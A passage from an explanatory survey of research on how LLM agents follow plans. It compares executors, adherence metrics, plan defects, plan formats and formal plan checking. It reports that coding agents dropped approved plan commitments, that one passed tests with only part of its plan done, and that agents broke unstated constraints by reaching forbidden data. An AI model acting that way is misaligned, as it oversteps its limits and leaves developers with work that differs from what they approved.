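To test the effect of extra attempts, the researchers ran the no-plan agent three times on each task and had the same judge pick a run. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek's score from 44.0% to 52.6%. Even a perfect judge would have reached only 60.0%, well below the search executor's 91.8%, so retrying doesn't explain most of search's gain there. But on SWE-bench, three attempts without a plan scored 41.0%, slightly more than search. On WebArena, a perfect judge would have reached 59.4% from the three attempts, compared with 58.0%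 for search. Because these runs used no plans, they can't show whether search does well because it follows its plans or because it tries several different ones.

The predefined executor is a better test of whether plans are followed faithfully, because it can't revise its plan or choose among several runs. It did better than a plan given as text in nine of the twelve combinations, the same in one and worse in two. The differences ranged from a 36-point gain for Gemma on ALFWorld to a 10-point loss for DeepSeek on WebArena. Gemma solved only 11.2% of the ALFWorld tasks without a plan, so the ReAct loop may have suited it badly. For DeepSeek, the predefined executor did better than no plan only on ALFWorld.

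This comparison is also confounded, because the plans differed. When DeepSeek could choose a type of plan for the text condition on ALFWorld, it usually chose a sequential one. A stricter experiment would run the same written plan with and without enforcement.

The study's adherence figures give a further reason to doubt that faithful following produced the gains. They show how much of each plan DeepSeek completed within the limit of 24 actions:

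| Executor and benchmark | Steps planned | Steps completed | Whole plan completed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined, ALFWorld | 5.9 | 87.1% | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| Hierarchical, ALFWorld | 13.1 | 81.2% | 37.1% | 84.0% |
| Predefined, SWE-bench | 4.8 | 29.7% | 1.0% | 37.2% |
| Hierarchical, SWE-bench | 13.7 | 16.3% | 0.5% | 44.2% |

On both benchmarks, the hierarchical executor completed a smaller share of its plan but solved more tasks. On SWE-bench it almost never finished a plan, yet it fixed 44.2% of the bugs, probably because its long plans contained many unnecessary steps. An executor can therefore enforce a plan's structure without completing the plan, and the structure may still help, for example by giving each worker a smaller problem.

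The enforced executors had the largest advantage on long tasks, where the ReAct loop's performance dropped sharply. On short tasks, several methods performed about equally well. This fits the idea that structure keeps an agent on track, though retries and delegation may also help more on long tasks.

The small effect of plans as text also fits the information view. Each model wrote its own plan, so it gained no outside knowledge, just as LLaDA gained none when it planned for itself.

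Plans that were rated higher did not lead to more success either. A language-model judge scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between a plan's score and success on the task was never stronger than 0.181. DeepSeek's text plans averaged 2.84 with 48% success, while its search plans averaged 2.53 with 91%. The correlation was just as weak for the predefined executor, which suggests that agents ignoring their plans was not the reason. Most of the average scores were close to the maximum, so the judge may not have distinguished good plans from bad ones well enough for a correlation to appear.

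Models were also poor at choosing a type of plan. When DeepSeek chose the plan type for each ALFWorld task, an approach called planning-as-routing, it scored 72.1%, about 20 points less than when it always used search. Oota and colleagues then shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the number of times it chose each type the same. The real choices did not do reliably better than the shuffled ones. Showing DeepSeek eight examples of tasks with suitable plan types raised its ALFWorld score from 65.6% to 81.2% in one setting, but gains elsewhere were much smaller.

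### Bad plans and failures to follow them

An agent can fail by planning a bad action or by not taking a good action it planned. *TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) measures these separately in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A planning error is a planned action that makes the goal unreachable, such as getting a box stuck against a wall. A sampling error is an action that differs from the planned one, which can happen because language models generate text partly at random.

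Let p be the chance of a planning error at each step and s the chance of a sampling error. Let b be the chance that departing from a good action makes the goal unreachable, and r the chance that departing from a bad action keeps it reachable. The goal then remains reachable after one step with probability

(1 − p)(1 − s × b) + p × s × r

A step succeeds if the planned action is good and the agent doesn't spoil it, or if the planned action is bad and the agent avoids it by accident. The probability that all T steps succeed is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases, raised to the power T.

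Jeong and colleagues compared three agents using GPT-4.1 mini:

| Agent | Planning errors | Sampling errors | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no full plan | 50.7% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Full plan as text | 47.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| TAPE | 36.7% | 0.0% | 46% |

The ReAct agent made about six times as many planning errors as sampling errors, so faithful execution alone would not have made it reliable. Adding a full plan to the prompt nearly halved the sampling errors but barely changed the planning errors.

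TAPE tries to reduce both. The model first writes several plans, and the system merges them into a graph in which plans can share situations. A solver picks the best path through the graph. The system then restricts the model's output to the next action on that path. After each action, the system compares the result with the prediction and makes a new plan if they differ.

The researchers also tested a version of TAPE in which they gave the model the chosen path as a suggestion instead of restricting its output, and success fell from 46% to 36%. Because both versions choose the path the same way, this comparison isolates the effect of following the plan more cleanly than the planning-as-routing results do. Each score has an uncertainty of about 5 points, so the size of the effect is unclear. Departing from the plan is also unusually harmful in Sokoban, since a single bad push can make the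 puzzle unsolvable.

### Coding agents and approved plans

Software repair gives agents more freedom to recover from a mistake. *From Plan to Action* analyzes 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system for fixing bugs, with four models. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The paper scores compliance with three fractions:

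- **Phase compliance:** the share of planned phases that appear in the run.
- **Order compliance:** the largest number of phases whose first appearances are in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Phase fidelity:** the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases that are in the plan, the run or both. Unplanned kinds of work lower this score.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the phase, order and fidelity scores. Suppose an agent reproduces the bug before it looks for the relevant code, then patches and validates as planned. It scores 1 for phases, 3/4 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives about 0.91 overall.

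Broad phases are much easier to recognize than the individual steps in the declared-plan study. Two annotators and the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 320 actions (kappa 0.99). But checking phases is a looser test, since an agent can go through all four and still ignore every detail of a plan.

Compliance varied by model. Devstral-small generally followed the phases in order but added other work. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely did unplanned work but often omitted or reordered phases. Runs that fixed the bug tended to have higher compliance. This doesn't show that compliance caused the success, because an easy bug could make both more likely. Agents also followed parts of the standard plan when they were given no plan, so some compliance comes from training rather than from the plan.

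Reminders provide better evidence that following a plan helps. Agents that were reminded of the plan every five steps violated it less and fixed more bugs. The reminders added no new facts, so this improvement is hard to explain if plans work only by supplying missing information. However, removing a phase from the plan hurt performance even when the agent usually skipped that phase, so a planned step may influence an agent that doesn't carry it out.

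Developers who use coding agents have also noticed that results can differ from plans. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT* and summarized one finding as "An accepted plan does not bind its implementation." One practitioner had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code. Others relied on small increments and testing rather than on the plan.

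Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but a later experiment gives some numbers. Sixteen developers each reviewed two plans, one in the usual planning mode of Claude Code or Codex and one in Waypoint, a tool that adds explicit assumptions and completion checks to plans. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without supervision. Felder and colleagues traced 51 commitments that the developers had asked for and the plans had included. The agents followed 42 of them:

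| Planning tool | Commitments | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planning mode | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Waypoint | 33 | 31 (94%) |

Six of the seven commitments that agents dropped in the usual mode concerned tests, final verification or delivering the work in increments. Waypoint may have helped because its plans end each phase with checks, many of which name a command to run and the expected result. But the developers also asked for different things in the two tools, so the difference doesn't measure adherence alone.

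All 32 implementations with a plan passed every test of the required behavior, but so did 16 implementations without one, so the plans didn't improve the test results. Yet one agent passed after finishing only the server side of its plan, without the planned changes to the website and mobile app. Its code also failed a basic consistency check. A developer who has approved a plan may care whether the agent follows it, even when doing so doesn't change the test score.

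### Reasoning that follows its own plan

Models follow plans more closely when they write the plan and the solution in one continuous text. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, trained small Qwen3 models to restate a problem, list its facts, write a numbered plan and then solve it. A judge model, QwQ-32B, checked whether the reasoning carried out every step of the plan in order and added none. Depending on the model and benchmark, 90–97% of solutions passed. Claude Opus, a judge from a different developer, passed 96–100%. Human raters passed 83–92% of the largest model's solutions.

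These rates are far higher than those in the declared-plan study, but the task is also easier. A mathematics problem doesn't change while the model works on it, and the model doesn't run into surprises such as an empty cupboard. The training also rewarded the models for mentioning the plan in their reasoning, though not for following it, which could make a solution look more faithful than it is. However, Claude Opus judged at least 91.8% of these mentions relevant to the surrounding reasoning.

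Sun and colleagues then tested whether the earlier sections affected the answer. They took problems the models had solved correctly, multiplied every number in the restatement, facts and plan by a random factor between two and five, and had the models solve the problems again. Accuracy fell by 27 to 50 points for the smallest model and by 4 to 19 points for the largest. The larger models often started with the wrong numbers, then returned to the original problem and corrected them.

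The sections influence the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the steps of the plan are responsible. The researchers told the model not to calculate anything in the plan when it wrote the training examples, so most of the altered numbers were probably in the restatement and the list of facts. An executor that used only the facts would have made the same mistakes.

### When an executor should depart from its plan

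The larger models that corrected the altered numbers were right to do so. An executor that notices a refund plan is missing its $50 threshold would also be right to depart from the plan. Low adherence can therefore result from good judgment as well as carelessness.

The formula from TAPE shows when departures pay off. It can be rearranged as

(1 − p) + s × [p × r − (1 − p) × b]

Departures help if the part in square brackets is positive, meaning that they rescue bad steps more often than they ruin good ones. If random departures ruin half of the good steps (b = 0.5) and rescue a quarter of the bad ones (r = 0.25), departing helps only if more than two-thirds of the planned steps are bad. An executor with good reasons for departing might ruin only 5% of good steps and rescue 45% of bad ones. Departing would then help if more than 10% of the planned steps were bad.

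Jeong and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that departures from the plan do more harm than good. This is plausible if departures are random slips, equally likely from good and bad steps, as their formula assumes. It is less plausible for a capable executor that departs mainly when it sees a problem.

TAPE enforces the plan while the results match its predictions and replans when they don't. Without replanning, success in Sokoban fell from 46% to 38%, a drop similar to the one from removing enforcement. This rule is sensible for plans that fail because the world differs from what the planner expected. If the plan is to take a tomato from the fridge and the fridge is empty, the executor should look elsewhere.

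However, the rule can't catch every bad plan. In the refund plan without the threshold, each step gives the predicted result, so only a comparison with the original question would reveal the mistake. If the threshold appears only in a policy document that the planner has read, an executor might instead take a correct instruction to leave out the $40 order for a mistake and change it.

Measures of adherence need to allow for justified changes to the plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives its judge a rubric that allows a top score after replanning if the replanning was necessary and the agent followed the new plan exactly. Oota and colleagues use an adapted version that scores an agent against its latest plan, so an agent can score well by rewriting its plan whenever it would otherwise deviate. This may partly explain why their sequential executor, which can revise its plan after every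 step, completed 100% of its steps on ALFWorld but solved only 63.3% of the tasks with DeepSeek.

A developer who approved a plan because it left the payment system alone may not want the agent to change that system, even if doing so would fix the bug. Felder and colleagues recommend that agents record where they depart from a plan, and that developers approve the plan again if its scope or assumptions change. In the refund case, the agent would report the missing threshold and wait instead of choosing between $14 and $18.

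## How plans fail: too many words, competing directions, missing decisions

An executor sometimes departs from a plan because the plan left it something to guess. The refund plan can go wrong this way in several forms. One version buries the steps in commentary:

> Refunds matter to customers, and shops handle them in many different ways. The three orders here differ in size, which is relevant because the refund applies only above $50. Percentages are easy to get wrong. Ten percent is the figure for the orders that qualify, and people usually report a single amount at the end.

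The executor has to guess which sentences are instructions. All the information is there, so a capable model would probably answer $14, but a program would have trouble splitting this text into steps.

Another version offers two directions:

1. Pick out the orders above $50.
2. Work out 10% of each order or of the total.
3. Add the amounts.

The executor has to choose between taking 10% of each large order and taking 10% of the total, and to guess which total the plan refers to. If it is the $140 total of the large orders, both directions give $14 and the choice doesn't matter. But 10% of all three orders is $18. An executor that follows both directions and adds the results gets $28 or $32.

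The shortest version is "Refund the large orders." It doesn't specify which orders count as large or how much to refund, so the executor might refund 10% of the $80 order ($8) or the full price of the two larger orders ($140).

An executor that is also given the question can repair all three plans. If the rule appears only in a policy document given only to the planner, the executor can repair just the wordy plan, which still contains the whole rule.

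### Length and irrelevance

Long plans aren't necessarily worse. Han and colleagues measured 300 plans from near the end of training for each version of their Qwen2.5-7B planner:

| Planner | Average tokens | Median tokens | Plans with 256 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 128.2 | 104.0 | 7.00% |
| Answer-only | 166.0 | 147.5 | 12.67% |
| TraceLift | 136.3 | 125.5 | 5.00% |

TraceLift's planner scored higher than the answer-only planner with plans about 30 tokens shorter. But the untrained planner wrote the shortest plans and had the lowest scores in both code and mathematics, so brevity doesn't explain the difference. Of the two trained planners, TraceLift's wrote plans that were 10 tokens longer around the middle of training and averaged 17 tokens shorter over the last 100 steps.

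Some of the flawed reasoning that Han and colleagues wrote to train their reward model was filler, either irrelevant explanation in code or content-free text in mathematics. The mathematics filler averaged 235 words, compared with 50 for the reference reasoning. A language-model judge gave it an average score of 0.29 out of 1, about the same as reasoning with a real mathematical error. But the instructions for both types were to replace useful content with filler, so the low scores could reflect the missing content rather than the extra words.

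An experiment would need two other kinds of plan to separate the effect of length from the effect of irrelevance. One would keep every useful step and add irrelevant sentences, like the refund plan with commentary. The other would be long but relevant, for example by writing out the comparison with $50 for each order, which might help a weak executor. The earlier filler experiments don't separate the two effects, because the random tokens given to LLaDA and the photography text given to the image generator replaced the plan instead of being added to it.

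When an executor has a fixed limit, a long plan can prevent it from reaching the last steps, even if all the detail is relevant. The executor that Kumar and colleagues used, for example, stops after 60 planned steps or 1,000 tokens.

### Competing directions

A planner often has to consider several routes before it can tell which one works. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, study "forks in the road", where several continuations are viable and the text so far gives too little information to choose between them. In one of their examples, the task is to find x, given that n = 10. One chain of variables starts with m = n + 12 and continues to k and h. The other is l = n + 19, j = l + 17 and x = j + 2. A solver that starts from n can compute either m or l next. Both calculations are correct, but only l leads to x, which is 48. A solver that works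 backward from x avoids the fork, because x depends only on j, j only on l, and l only on n.

The researchers trained small models on solutions written either forward or backward. Models trained on backward solutions quickly became almost perfect, while those trained on forward solutions got steadily better at answering in one attempt. But the forward-trained models' chance of finding the answer at least once in many attempts rose and then fell, because they became highly confident in whichever branch they chose, right or wrong. This decline disappeared when the researchers kept the forward order but added a short reason for each choice.

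Nguyen and colleagues also compared linear reasoning, which goes straight to an answer, with backtracking, in which a model revisits its steps and considers alternatives. They steered models toward one or the other by fixing the first word of the response. Starting with "Okay" usually led to backtracking, while "To" led to shorter, linear reasoning. Backtracking improved performance by up to 60% on arithmetic in unusual number bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, but linear reasoning did better on simple factual questions, such as naming the capital of France.

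In all of these tests, the same model explored the alternatives and gave the answer. No study appears to isolate the effect of competing directions in a plan handed to another model. Testing this would require giving one executor two versions of a plan, one with an unresolved choice and one with the choice made. The closest real example is a single case, the vowel-counting plan that listed y among the ordinary vowels and also adjusted for it separately.

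There is still good reason to expect that exploring alternatives can help a planner but hurt an executor. A planner that considers using 10% of the total and then rejects the idea has lost only a few tokens. If the rejected idea stays in the plan, the executor may choose it, combine it with the right one, or act on it before reaching the correction. Kumar and colleagues' executor carries out the planned actions strictly in order, so in a real shop it might send the wrong refund before reaching a later "no, use each order instead."

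A plan can include alternatives without making them compete. For example, "Look on the countertops, then in the sink if there is no cup" names two places and specifies when to check each. Alternatives can also stay in separate plans. Oota and colleagues tested a search executor that tries each plan from a fresh start.

### Missing decisions

A missing decision can be very small. Han and colleagues describe cases in which weaker plans omitted a detail and TraceLift's planner supplied it:

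| Task | Missing from weaker plans | Supplied by TraceLift's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only strings of the form "ab_cd" | The whole string must match the pattern | Markers for the start and end of the string |
| Check whether a dictionary's keys are all lowercase or all uppercase | Some keys may not be text | A check that every key is text, before the check on case |
| Compute Fibonacci numbers | The method must be fast enough | A loop that keeps the last two values |
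| Find a runner's average speed over a week | The total running time | 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6 hours |
| Find how many loaves a bakery sold in the afternoon | The afternoon share applies to what was left after the morning | The number of loaves left, then the share |

The paper groups its cases into patterns that include boundary conditions, type or format guards, complexity limits, and tracking units and quantities. A fix can be as short as the two characters `^` and `$` in the string task. Without these markers, the executor's code could accept "99ab_cd!" because part of it fits the pattern.

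Han and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate TraceLift's successes and don't report how often each omission occurs. Some of the weaker plans also contained errors. In a problem about three pet owners, one plan added up the pets of only two. An executor could follow that plan without guessing and still get the wrong total.

Their list of planted defects is more systematic:

| Code | Mathematics |
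|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | Arithmetic slip |
| Missing edge case | Wrong operation |
| Off-by-one error | Dropped case |
| False assumption about the program's state | Unit mismatch |
| Method too slow for the input size | Unsupported jump |
| Vague pseudo-solution | Premature answer |
| Long, irrelevant explanation | Long, content-free text |

The researchers made this list to train the reward model, so it isn't a survey of how real plans fail. They report how well the reward model detected each mathematics defect (arithmetic slips were the hardest to detect, at 97.79%), but not how much any defect reduced an executor's performance. They could measure this by giving their 18,764 flawed pieces of mathematical reasoning to a frozen executor and comparing the uplift for each type of defect. That test would still miss competing directions, because neither list includes an unresolved choice.

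### Ambiguous and missing instructions

The closest controlled comparison of ambiguous and missing information varies the user's request, not the plan. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version is complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Context includes which files or data sources to use, and constraints are rules about what the agent may access or change.

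The study covered five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it reads. Three runs per combination made 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the intended task and obeyed all of its constraints, including any the request left out.

| Request | Completed | Succeeded | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
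| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Missing information did more damage than ambiguous information in every category, presumably because an ambiguous instruction still narrows the possibilities. Agents used the most resources when context was ambiguous, probably because they spent time finding and comparing the possible sources.

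The missing constraints are most like the refund plan without its $50 threshold. Agents completed these tasks about as often as they did with complete instructions, but every completed run broke a rule. A user who checked only whether the work was finished would have missed the violations. The 0.0% success rate is partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers gave agents tools that could reach forbidden data, and agents without the rule had no reason to avoid those tools.

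The ranking also depends on whether agents' questions get answered. In the experiment, agents could ask questions but received no answers. Huang and colleagues estimated the success rate if every run that asked a question had then gone as well as a run with complete instructions. Success would have risen to 36.6% with a missing goal and 31.6% with an ambiguous one, reversing their order. With missing constraints, it would have reached only 3.2%. So an obvious gap in a plan may be safer than a subtle one, provided the executor can ask about it and get an answer.

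A model that works best with complete instructions may not be the best at handling gaps. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete requests but the lowest average success rates on underspecified ones. These results may overstate the harm from similar gaps in a plan, because an executor that also has the original request can look for the missing details there.

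### Plans that don't parse

Some plans fail before anyone tries to carry them out. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns programming problems into formal specifications and programs. One model, the planner, chooses the algorithm and writes a plan in JSON, a structured data format. Another model writes the program. To select a planner, the researchers had three models each write one plan per problem for 30 problems, 26 of them hard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged the plans that parsed.

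| Planner | Parsed | No defect found | Unsafe counter | Too slow | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 22 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30 | 18 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

An "unsafe counter" plan relies on an added counter to make the program stop, which can hide that the method would otherwise run forever. A "shallow" plan rejects an existing definition for answering the wrong question but doesn't name a more specific one to reuse. The judge also looked for three other defects but found none.

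A third of Kimi-K3's plans failed to parse, although none had reached the length limit. Of those that did parse, 80% had no defect, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 76%. So a planner can reason well and still be a poor choice for a system that needs a strict format. When a plan doesn't parse, this system retries once, and if the retry also fails, the problem goes unsolved. The harm depends on what receives the plan, since a language model might have read the same plan without difficulty.

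The defect counts are less reliable than the parse rates. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the same 79 parsed plans, it agreed with the first judge on whether a plan was free of defects in 82% of cases, and the two DeepSeek planners swapped places in the ranking. Both judges were also candidates for the role of planner. Wang and colleagues didn't run the plans in this comparison, so it doesn't show how many defects would have caused a program to fail.

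### Too much detail

Making every decision in advance can also be a mistake. Consider this refund plan:

1. Take 10% of $60.
2. Take 10% of $80.
3. Add $6 and $8.

The executor doesn't have to guess anything, but the plan becomes wrong as soon as the customer places another order over $50. On a website, an instruction to click "Order history" may fail because the link is called "My orders".

In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) saw some web agents fail because the plans they were executing told them to look for exact words or sections of a page, when a looser instruction would have been enough. The paper doesn't report how many failures had this cause.

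Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, argue that most planners use one level of detail for everything, which is too much for simple tasks and too little for hard ones. Their planner starts with a coarse plan and adds up to two more detailed levels. To create its training data, they tried plans with one, two and three levels on each task and kept the one that worked best, preferring fewer levels. These are the success rates in ALFWorld, the simulated household, on tasks unlike those in training:

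| Executor | No plan | Untrained GPT-4o's plan | Trained planner, one level | Trained planner, adapted detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7% | 20.9% | 52.2% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 53.0% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.5% | 55.2% | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.3% | 38.8% | 78.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-4o's plans lowered the success of both Qwen models by about 20 points. Too much detail may be why, but an untrained planner may also have written steps that didn't suit the environment. Comparing the two trained planners is more informative. The one-level planner comes from MPO, an earlier method that also selects plans by how well an executor does with them. Adapting the detail added 3 to 7 points, much less than most executors had gained from the one-level planner. In ScienceWorld, the simulated science experiments, the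 effect was even smaller, ranging from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.2.

The right amount of detail in a plan depends on whether the planner or the executor has the information. A planner that has read the refund policy should specify the threshold, because the executor can't work it out. But a web agent's planner may have seen only the first page, while the executor will see the later ones, so it makes sense to leave the exact links and buttons to the executor.

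### Numbered steps, checklists, pseudocode and narratives

The best way to write a plan down may also vary by executor. Zambrano and colleagues tested four forms on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites:

- **Numbered steps:** subgoals in order.
- **Checklist:** requirements that must hold, in no fixed order, such as "The email field contains a valid address."
- **Pseudocode:** an informal program with conditions and loops.
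- **Narrative:** a paragraph describing what to do.

The planner received the task and a screenshot of the first page, then wrote one plan. The executor could take up to 30 actions and couldn't change the plan. GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each served as planner and executor in every combination, with five runs per task.

Zambrano and colleagues split the success rate into two parts. The achievement rate is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in five runs. Solved-task consistency is the share of successful runs on those tasks alone. Multiplying them gives the overall success rate:

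success rate = achievement rate × solved-task consistency

Suppose an agent tries three tasks five times each, solves one of them twice, and never solves the others. Its achievement rate is 1/3 and its consistency is 2/5, so its success rate is 2/15, or 13.3%.

Measuring consistency separately from the share of tasks solved at least once can show differences in reliability that the share alone does not. When GPT-4.1 mini was both planner and executor, it solved 5.1% of the tasks (about eight) at least once with numbered steps and the same share with narratives. But its consistency on those tasks was 42% with numbered steps and 75% with narratives.

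Averaging each executor's success rate over the three planners gives:

| Executor | Numbered steps | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

GPT-4.1 mini did best with narratives and Qwen with checklists, while Gemini's best form depended on the planner. Narratives had the highest average across all nine combinations, at 3.5%, compared with 2.5% to 2.8% for the other forms. This doesn't fit well with the idea that easily parsed plans are more useful, since a paragraph is harder to split into steps than a numbered list. A plan that is easy to parse may not be easy for a language model to follow.

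The differences are small, however. One percentage point is about eight runs out of 790. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, the success rate was 3.8% for narratives and 2.1% for numbered steps, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.6 points. The researchers seem to have calculated these errors as if five attempts at the same task were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The planners also wrote each form separately under different instructions. The researchers told them to consider possible obstacles when writing pseudocode, for example. Some of the differences could therefore come from the content of the plans.

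The scores are low because Zambrano and colleagues chose hard tasks. They first ran five models without a separate planner, five times each, on 381 tasks, and kept the 158 that no model solved in any run. Agents with plans then solved 45 of these at least once, and the researchers credit planning for every such success.

That conclusion is too strong, because they didn't run the agents without a plan again on the selected tasks. Some tasks may have failed 25 times by bad luck. The number of tasks that no run had solved fell from 188 after one round of runs to 158 after five, and they acknowledge that more runs could have reduced it further. The agents with plans also had up to 195 attempts per task, counting every combination of models and forms and a version that rewrote its plan after each action. If an agent solves a task 1% of the time without a plan, it has a 78% chance of failing 25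 times in a row, but an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 195 attempts.

An agent is unlikely to solve a task by luck in most of its five runs with one form of plan, so planning probably helped with some of the tasks solved that often. But 45 is best read as an upper limit on the number of tasks that became solvable because of a plan.

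## Scoring a plan by checking its steps

The web-agent experiments compared forms of plan by how often the agent succeeded, so every score depended on the executor as well as the plan. A program can check a plan without an executor if it is given the permitted actions, their preconditions and effects, and the goal.

### Five measures applied to one plan

Suppose a shop's refund software permits seven actions:

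| Action | Precondition |
|---|---|
| Open the order | The order exists |
| Calculate the refund | The order is open |
| Record the amount | There is a calculated refund |
| Get a manager's approval | The amount is on record |
| Pay the refund | A manager has approved it |
| Email the customer | The order is open |
| Close the order | The order is open |

The goal has two conditions: the customer has the refund, and the order is closed. A planner forgets the approval and writes:

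1. Open the order.
2. Calculate the refund.
3. Record the amount.
4. Pay the refund.
5. Email the customer.
6. Close the order.

Step 4 fails because no manager has approved the refund. The plan's scores are:

| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Parse rate | Plans that parse / plans written | 1/1 = 100% |
| Share of permitted actions | Steps that use a permitted action / steps planned | 6/6 = 100% |
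| Execution fidelity | Steps that can be executed / steps planned | 3/6 = 50%, or 5/6 = 83% |
| Formal executability | Plans in which every step's preconditions hold / plans written | 0/1 = 0% |
| Validity | Formally executable plans that reach the goal / plans written | 0/1 = 0% |

Execution fidelity has two possible values, depending on how the checker treats a failed step. A checker that stops at the first failure counts only steps 1 to 3, while one that skips the failed step also counts steps 5 and 6, because the order is still open.

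If the checker stops at the first failed step, the score depends on where the mistake is. In a six-step plan, a failure at step 1 gives 0% and a failure at step 6 gives 83%, even if both are equally easy to fix. If the checker skips the failed step and continues, the score depends on how many later steps need that step. Leaving out "Open the order" would make every other step fail, so both methods would give 0%.

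Skipping can reveal several mistakes in one pass, which is useful for training a planner, but it can also give a harmful plan a high score. The refund plan scores 83%, yet it emails the customer and closes the order without issuing the refund.

### Executable steps and solved problems

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared execution fidelity with success on 93 PDDL problems. It tested nine language models, all since superseded, and Fast Downward, a conventional planning program. It counted the steps each plan could execute before its first violation.

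| Planner | Steps planned | Steps executed | Execution fidelity | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 67.9% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking | 39.0 | 19.9 | 51.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-o1 | 26.2 | 19.2 | 73.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama 405B | 25.5 | 3.6 | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Fast Downward | 39.6 | 39.6 | 100% | 97.8% |

The paper's text gives Claude Sonnet 3.5 a fidelity of 51.1%, but the step counts in its table show that this figure belongs to Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking. The contrast is larger with the corrected figures, because the newer Claude model solved many more problems but executed a much smaller share of its steps.

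The results for each type of problem explain most of this:

| Problems | Sonnet 3.5: fidelity | Sonnet 3.5: solved | Sonnet 3.7 Thinking: fidelity | Sonnet 3.7 Thinking: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing drinks | 27% | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| Stacking blocks | 72% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Running an elevator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Directing satellites | 98% | 45% | 94% | 85% |
| Tidying a house | 18% | 5% | 12% | 5% |

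The overall fidelity score divides the total number of executed steps by the total number of planned steps, so longer plans count more. Both models nearly always failed at mixing drinks, but Sonnet 3.7 Thinking's failed plans had about 100 steps, while Sonnet 3.5's had about 15. Averaging the five percentages instead gives 65% for Sonnet 3.7 Thinking and 63% for Sonnet 3.5, which reverses their ranking.

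On the satellite problems, 98% of the steps in Sonnet 3.5's plans were executable, but the model solved only 45% of the problems, a gap that averaging doesn't explain. Its plans were half as long as the other model's, so many probably ended before meeting every goal.

Fidelity also excludes problems for which a model writes no plan. GPT-o1 sometimes wrongly concluded that a problem had no solution. These answers counted as failures but didn't change its fidelity, because they added nothing to either step count.

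### Chain of thought and the subsequence reward

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn measured formal executability and validity separately to find out why methods that improve mathematical reasoning did not seem to help with planning. They trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on planning problems with solutions of 3 to 16 actions, and tested it on problems needing 17 to 32 actions and on two kinds of problem it had not seen in training.

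In one form of chain of thought, the model wrote out each action's preconditions and effects. In the other, it restated the goal and estimated how many steps remained. All the chain-of-thought versions were also trained on problem descriptions with shuffled sentences, so the fair comparison is with the second row.

| Training | Longer problems: executable | Longer problems: valid | New kinds: executable | New kinds: valid |
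|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems and solutions | 42.3% | 34.8% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 48.3% | 35.0% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Shuffled, with preconditions and effects | 43.0% | 29.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Shuffled, with goal and steps remaining | 18.7% | 12.1% | 53.4% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 41.5% | 23.0% | 12.5% |

The model that wrote out preconditions and effects produced plans for new kinds of problem that were all executable but never valid. On longer problems, writing these out lowered both executability and validity, so Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn's conclusion that chain of thought improves executability more than validity holds only for plans about as long as those in training. To test the role of length, they supplied the first 15 correct actions of the longer problems. The version that used both forms of chain of thought improved the most, with its share of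 valid plans rising from 23.8% to 54.2%.

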